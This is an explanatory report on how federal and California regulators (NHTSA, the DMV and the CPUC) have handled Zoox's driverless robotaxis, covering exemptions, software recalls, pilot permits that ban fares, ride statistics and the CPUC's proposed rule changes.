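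NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's argument that the car was at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the robotaxi's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle. But he said NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). NHTSA has no federal standard for automated driving to measure the system against, though Morrison expected the first ones by the end of the Trump administration.

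NHTSA therefore used the conditions of the exemption to supervise the driving. Zoox must report crashes and cars that stop where they shouldn't. It must also file monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and tell the agency about major software and hardware releases. It has to publish maps of where the cars operate, and all its remote operators must be in the United States. NHTSA sets the detailed terms in "operational authorizations", which it can loosen or tighten without reopening the exemption.

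The grant removed the federal ban on fares but left them subject to state and local approval.

Zoox may not need exemptions indefinitely. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists standards that the agency is revising or plans to revise for cars without human drivers, and suggests that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. The list includes seven of the eight standards NHTSA waived for Zoox. It omits the glass standard, so Zoox may have to change its windows or seek another waiver.

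### Recalls of cars already on the road

NHTSA can also act on how a robotaxi drives, even when the state has authorized the driving. Its main tool is the recall, which for a robotaxi may mean a software update to the whole fleet.

Zoox's hard-braking recall began with two crashes in April 2024, both involving converted test vehicles with safety drivers aboard. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside the car, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the car from behind. Four days later, another motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind in San Francisco, according to Zoox's *Chronology*. NHTSA opened an investigation. Zoox had installed corrected software on all the affected vehicles by November 2024 and filed a recall of 258 vehicles in March 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).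 NHTSA then closed its investigation, citing the recall and data from Zoox indicating that the update had resolved the problem.

In May 2025 Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after an empty robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas, EVMagz reported. NHTSA was still disputing the robotaxi's certification at the time. The recall was for a fault in the driving software, which the agency could address without first deciding whether the car needed mirrors.

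The July 2026 recall covered 105 robotaxis, which Reuters described as Zoox's fleet. Their software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes, and driving there with reduced visibility could increase the risk of a crash. Zoox filed the recall on July 8 and updated it on July 16, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The affected software had been on the road since April 23. The updated filing changed its last date in use from July 8 to July 15, which suggests that some cars ran it for another week.

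Morrison had written to autonomous-vehicle developers that month about driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The recall corrected what the cars could detect. California's new emergency-response rules address much the same problem by giving the company duties to first responders.

NHTSA granted the commercial exemption two weeks after the updated recall filing. Zoox had 105 cars, about 4 percent of one year's allowance, so the cap was not yet limiting its fleet. The exemption also gave NHTSA a faster remedy than a recall. If the agency identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order all exempted cars to stop operating, which would halt Zoox's robotaxi service in California even if every state permit remained valid.

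## Why may Zoox carry the public in California but not charge them?

The CPUC has admitted Zoox to two pilot programs that let it carry the public but ban fares. To charge passengers, Zoox must join the CPUC's driverless deployment program, which requires a DMV deployment permit that Zoox did not have until the fall of 2026. NHTSA's demonstration exemption also barred fares for a year, until the commercial exemption of July 2026 ended that ban.

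### The pilot permits

In December 2018 Zoox received the first permit the CPUC had issued for carrying the public in autonomous vehicles. The permit required a safety driver, so Zoox could use its Highlanders, but it barred Zoox from charging passengers. Zoox planned to launch a fully autonomous passenger service by the end of 2020, according to KQED's *Peninsula Startup Zoox Gets 1st State Permit for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*. At the time it was testing prototypes of its own vehicle at off-street sites, including a former naval air station in Alameda. The public first rode in the finished robotaxi in 2025, and paid rides began in 2026.

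Zoox applied to join the driverless pilot on July 19, 2023, five months after its robotaxi first carried employees in Foster City. The CPUC added the pilot to Zoox's permit on February 21, 2024, and renewed the permit that December. The permit now runs until December 21, 2027.

The CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* for Zoox prohibits the company from accepting "any monetary compensation for transportation provided in test autonomous vehicles". Like the DMV's ban on compensation for test rides, this prohibition appears to include payments by third parties. The permit also requires Zoox to insure its vehicles and keep a list of them on file with the CPUC.

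### Rules written for limousines

Charter-party carriers, including limousine companies, must follow a CPUC rulebook called General Order 157-E. It is written for vehicles with commercial registration and the equipment a human driver needs. Zoox's robotaxi had neither when it joined the driverless pilot.

A company in a pilot program can ask CPUC staff for an exemption. It must show that the exemption fits the purpose of the pilot and that its operations will be "functionally equivalent" to what the general order requires, meaning they achieve the same result another way. An exemption lasts up to 12 months, and staff may renew it once for another 12, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed revision of the robotaxi rules.

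On February 16, Zoox (2024) asked for an exemption from commercial registration. Its 2023-model robotaxis ran on manufacturer's plates, which let a vehicle maker drive unregistered vehicles on public roads. Zoox argued that the plates made no difference to its operations, so its service would be functionally equivalent. The CPUC agreed five days later, when it admitted Zoox to the driverless pilot.

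Zoox also wrote that it would register its robotaxis commercially from the 2024 model year. But in February 2025, the CPUC granted another exemption because Zoox's vehicles were running on manufacturer's plates.

The inspection rules caused more difficulty. A carrier must put each vehicle through a 19-point inspection before using it and again every 12 months or 50,000 miles, and must keep the records for three years. Several items on the checklist do not fit Zoox's robotaxi, which has no conventional windshield wipers, rearview mirrors, speedometer or front-seat adjuster, no horn in a steering wheel and, because it is electric, no muffler or exhaust system.

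On December 16, 2024, five days before Zoox's permit was due to expire, CPUC staff told the company that it needed an exemption from these rules. By then the robotaxi had been in the driverless pilot for ten months. Zoox asked for the exemption on December 18, and the CPUC granted it on December 21.

Zoox argued that a company has to inspect only the legally required equipment that its vehicle actually has. It also said its daily manual inspections and continuous automatic monitoring were functionally equivalent to the required checks. Those practices are reasonable ways to look after the equipment the robotaxi has, but they don't show that its design is safe without wipers.

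Zoox relied on federal law for that. Zoox (2024) told the CPUC in a letter that the robotaxi was "certified to all applicable" federal safety standards. That was accurate, since Zoox had certified it. But Zoox also wrote that California excuses autonomous vehicles from such equipment if they comply with federal regulations, and that its robotaxi did. NHTSA had been investigating that claim since March 2023, which Zoox did not mention in the letter. NHTSA sent Zoox its inspectors' findings of apparent violations the same month.

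Zoox changed the basis of its request after NHTSA exempted the robotaxi on August 4, 2025. It discussed the exemption with CPUC staff three days later and sent an updated letter on August 14. Zoox (2025) quoted its earlier statement about certification and replaced it with the NHTSA exemption, "to reflect the change in Zoox's FMVSS certification status". The argument was otherwise almost the same, but it now relied on a federal decision instead of Zoox's own declaration. Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, also signed a statement under penalty of perjury that the company's operations were functionally equivalent.

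The CPUC does not appear to have published a reply. The inspection exemption was due to end on December 21, 2025, and the registration exemption on February 20, 2026. The CPUC permit list shows no renewal for Zoox's driverless pilot, but it may be out of date, because it still includes Cruise's suspended permits.

Zoox kept carrying passengers after both dates, and nothing in the CPUC's September 2026 proposal suggests that the exemptions had lapsed. Staff may have renewed them without updating the list. The registration exemption would have been harder to extend, because Zoox had used up its 24 months if the 2025 grant counted as a renewal of the 2024 one. But Zoox would no longer have needed that exemption if it had registered its cars commercially by then.

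### Free rides in San Francisco

Zoox began offering free rides in San Francisco in November 2025, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). Riders join a waiting list for the Zoox Explorers program and give the company feedback in return. In May 2026 Zoox opened a downtown lounge where visitors can look inside the vehicles and take demonstration rides. The next month it added trips to eight restaurants and to landmarks such as the Ferry Building. By December the service ran from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. daily, but Zoox had not said when it would open to everyone, Maxwell reported.

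The company's quarterly filings with the CPUC show how quickly the pilots grew. Platform Aeronaut tabulated the trip and passenger counts below, and the last column is calculated from the mileage in the filings.

| Month in 2026 | Trips | Passengers | Share of miles with passengers aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,476 | 6,562 | 25% |
| February | 7,441 | 8,759 | 29% |
| March | 11,036 | 13,082 | 32% |
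| April | 10,209 | 12,361 | 32% |
| May | 12,856 | 15,540 | 45% |
| June | 13,386 | 16,047 | 43% |

These figures combine the two pilots, but the driverless pilot accounts for more than 98 percent of the individual trip records from April to June. Over the six months, Zoox made about 60,000 trips with 72,000 passengers. Most people evidently rode alone, since the four-seat cars carried an average of 1.2 passengers per trip.

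The cars also drove a smaller share of their miles empty. In January they drove three miles without passengers for every mile with them, and by June they drove about four without passengers for every three with them. The average ride grew from 1.6 to 2.5 miles, mostly in May.

Because the rides are free, the growth is weak evidence of how many people would pay for them. The waiting list and the small fleet also limit the number of trips. Zoox had about 100 vehicles in September, compared with nearly 4,000 for Waymo, according to TechSpot.

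### Paid rides in Las Vegas

Zoox began charging riders in Las Vegas, its first paid market, within six weeks of the federal commercial exemption taking effect. TechSpot reported that fares were slightly higher than for standard Uber and Lyft trips.

Zoox uses the same robotaxi in Nevada and California, and the federal exemption allows fares in both states. The difference comes from state permission. Nevada had cleared Zoox to charge by the time the federal ban ended, while in California Zoox was still waiting for the DMV and had not yet completed the CPUC's process.

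Zoox also launched its first airport service in Las Vegas in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). The CPUC's existing rules bar driverless pilot rides at airports, even free ones, but a company in the driverless deployment program may serve an airport that consents.

Las Vegas probably accounts for most of Zoox's passengers so far. Zoox had counted more than half a million riders by July 2026, but only about 72,000 of them appear in the California filings for the first half of that year.

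### What Zoox still needs before it can charge

Zoox had applied for the DMV's deployment permit by September 2026. Its vice president of communications and marketing, Carly Wyatt, called the application "a couple-month process", and Zoox had the permit by November 5.

The CPUC still requires 30 days of operation under that permit, a passenger safety plan and a commissioners' vote. If Zoox started operating under the permit by November 5, it could have completed the 30 days by early December.

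Zoox must also give up the manufacturer's plates on any robotaxi it uses for paid rides. The CPUC considers those plates suitable only for limited testing and demonstration, and requires commercial registration for deployment.

The CPUC's treatment of Waymo shows what to expect. In August 2026 it approved Waymo's request to charge for driverless rides in more of California and to add a new vehicle, the Ojai. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff explained that they leave the safety of the driving to the DMV and concentrate on the passengers. The safety plan must cover matters such as these:

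- how passengers find the right car, get in and get out safely
- how they reach the company during a ride, and how quickly it responds
- what the company does about a hostile person inside or outside the car
- how the same protections work for passengers with disabilities
- how it prevents assault and harassment if strangers share a ride.

Staff can question a company about the details of its plan. In May 2026 they asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during a major disruption. Waymo described its age checks when people open accounts, its ways of detecting minors in the car, and its incident response teams. The staff accepted the answers and approved the plan.

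The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System and its Taxicab Advisory Committee had protested. Both argued that robotaxis would hurt the taxi industry and that local governments should have a say. The transit system also warned that Waymo's cars could block streets or trolley tracks, pointing to a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025.

CPUC staff rejected both protests without deciding whether these concerns were justified. Protesters may argue, for example, that an application contains material errors or that approving it would break the law, but they may not reopen a policy the commission has already settled. Staff referred questions about road safety to the DMV and questions about taxis and local control to the CPUC's rulemaking. Protesters would therefore have a better chance of stopping Zoox by finding a gap in its passenger safety plan than by arguing against robotaxis in general.

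Waymo's four applications for driverless fares also give some idea of the wait:

| What Waymo asked for | Filed | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
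| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 |

Only the 2022 application initially needed a commissioners' vote, because it was Waymo's first. Staff could approve the others, although opponents of the 2024 expansion took it to the commissioners, who upheld it that June. Zoox's first application will also need a vote. If it takes eight months, as Waymo's did, an application filed in December 2026 would win approval in August 2027. The CPUC could move faster now that it has more experience, but Zoox's unfamiliar kind of vehicle could slow the review.

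### The CPUC's proposed new rules

The CPUC may change some of these requirements before it votes on Zoox. Its current rulemaking, which the CPUC (2025) opened in August 2025, also covers subjects such as personally owned autonomous vehicles and partnerships with other passenger carriers. On September 4, 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision on several issues, including exemptions. It has no legal effect unless the commissioners adopt it, which they could do as early as October 8. The CPUC was still adopting new rules on October 30, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

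Baker's proposal would resolve most of Zoox's problems with General Order 157-E. A company would no longer need an exemption from inspecting equipment its vehicle lacks, if neither state nor federal law requires that equipment. Other exemptions would last as long as the company kept its CPUC authorization and the relevant facts stayed the same.

The proposal defends this partly on the grounds that nobody had contested the existing exemptions and no related safety problems had appeared. The lack of opposition is weak evidence, because staff granted the December 2024 inspection exemption three days after Zoox asked for it, which gave outsiders little time to object.

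On other issues, the companies disagreed with cities and labor groups:

| Issue | Zoox's position | Cities and labor | Baker's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing where and when driverless pilot cars may operate | The DMV's information is enough | San Francisco, Los Angeles and Santa Monica want more disclosure | Companies must provide maps, hours, speeds and weather limits for publication |
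| Driverless pilot rides at airports | Allow them if the airport consents, without publishing the consent | San Francisco taxi workers want a moratorium on commercial airport service until the CPUC resolves key issues | Allow them with the airport's written consent, which the CPUC would publish |
| Restoring a pilot permit after a DMV suspension | Automatic, unless the suspension concerned passenger safety | Local branches of the union SEIU want state and local agencies to approve it | CPUC staff may restore it once the company shows it has fixed the problem |

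Zoox, Waymo and Volkswagen also opposed any new requirement to tell passengers about purpose-built vehicles or get their consent. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had asked the CPUC in January to broaden its questions about such vehicles. Baker proposed delaying larger changes because there was little evidence yet about how these vehicles affect passengers. In the meantime, a company adding a new type of vehicle would have to update its passenger notices and, for driverless service, its safety plan. Current rules require it to show passengers a photo of the car.

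Baker summarized no views from disability groups, but several had supported Waymo's expansion, including LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired and the National Federation of the Blind of California. Supporters argued that driverless cars could give people with disabilities more ways to travel. Zoox may get similar support because it already partners with LightHouse and other disability organizations in San Francisco.

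Local control remains the biggest dispute. In its 2020 decision, the CPUC declined to let cities veto robotaxi services, and Baker's proposal would not let them either. On October 29, 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers and public employees rallied outside the commission's meeting in San Francisco, and local officials joined their call for more say over robotaxis. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that transport officials in San Diego were still pressing for local control in November, after an incident at a trolley station there and a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways.
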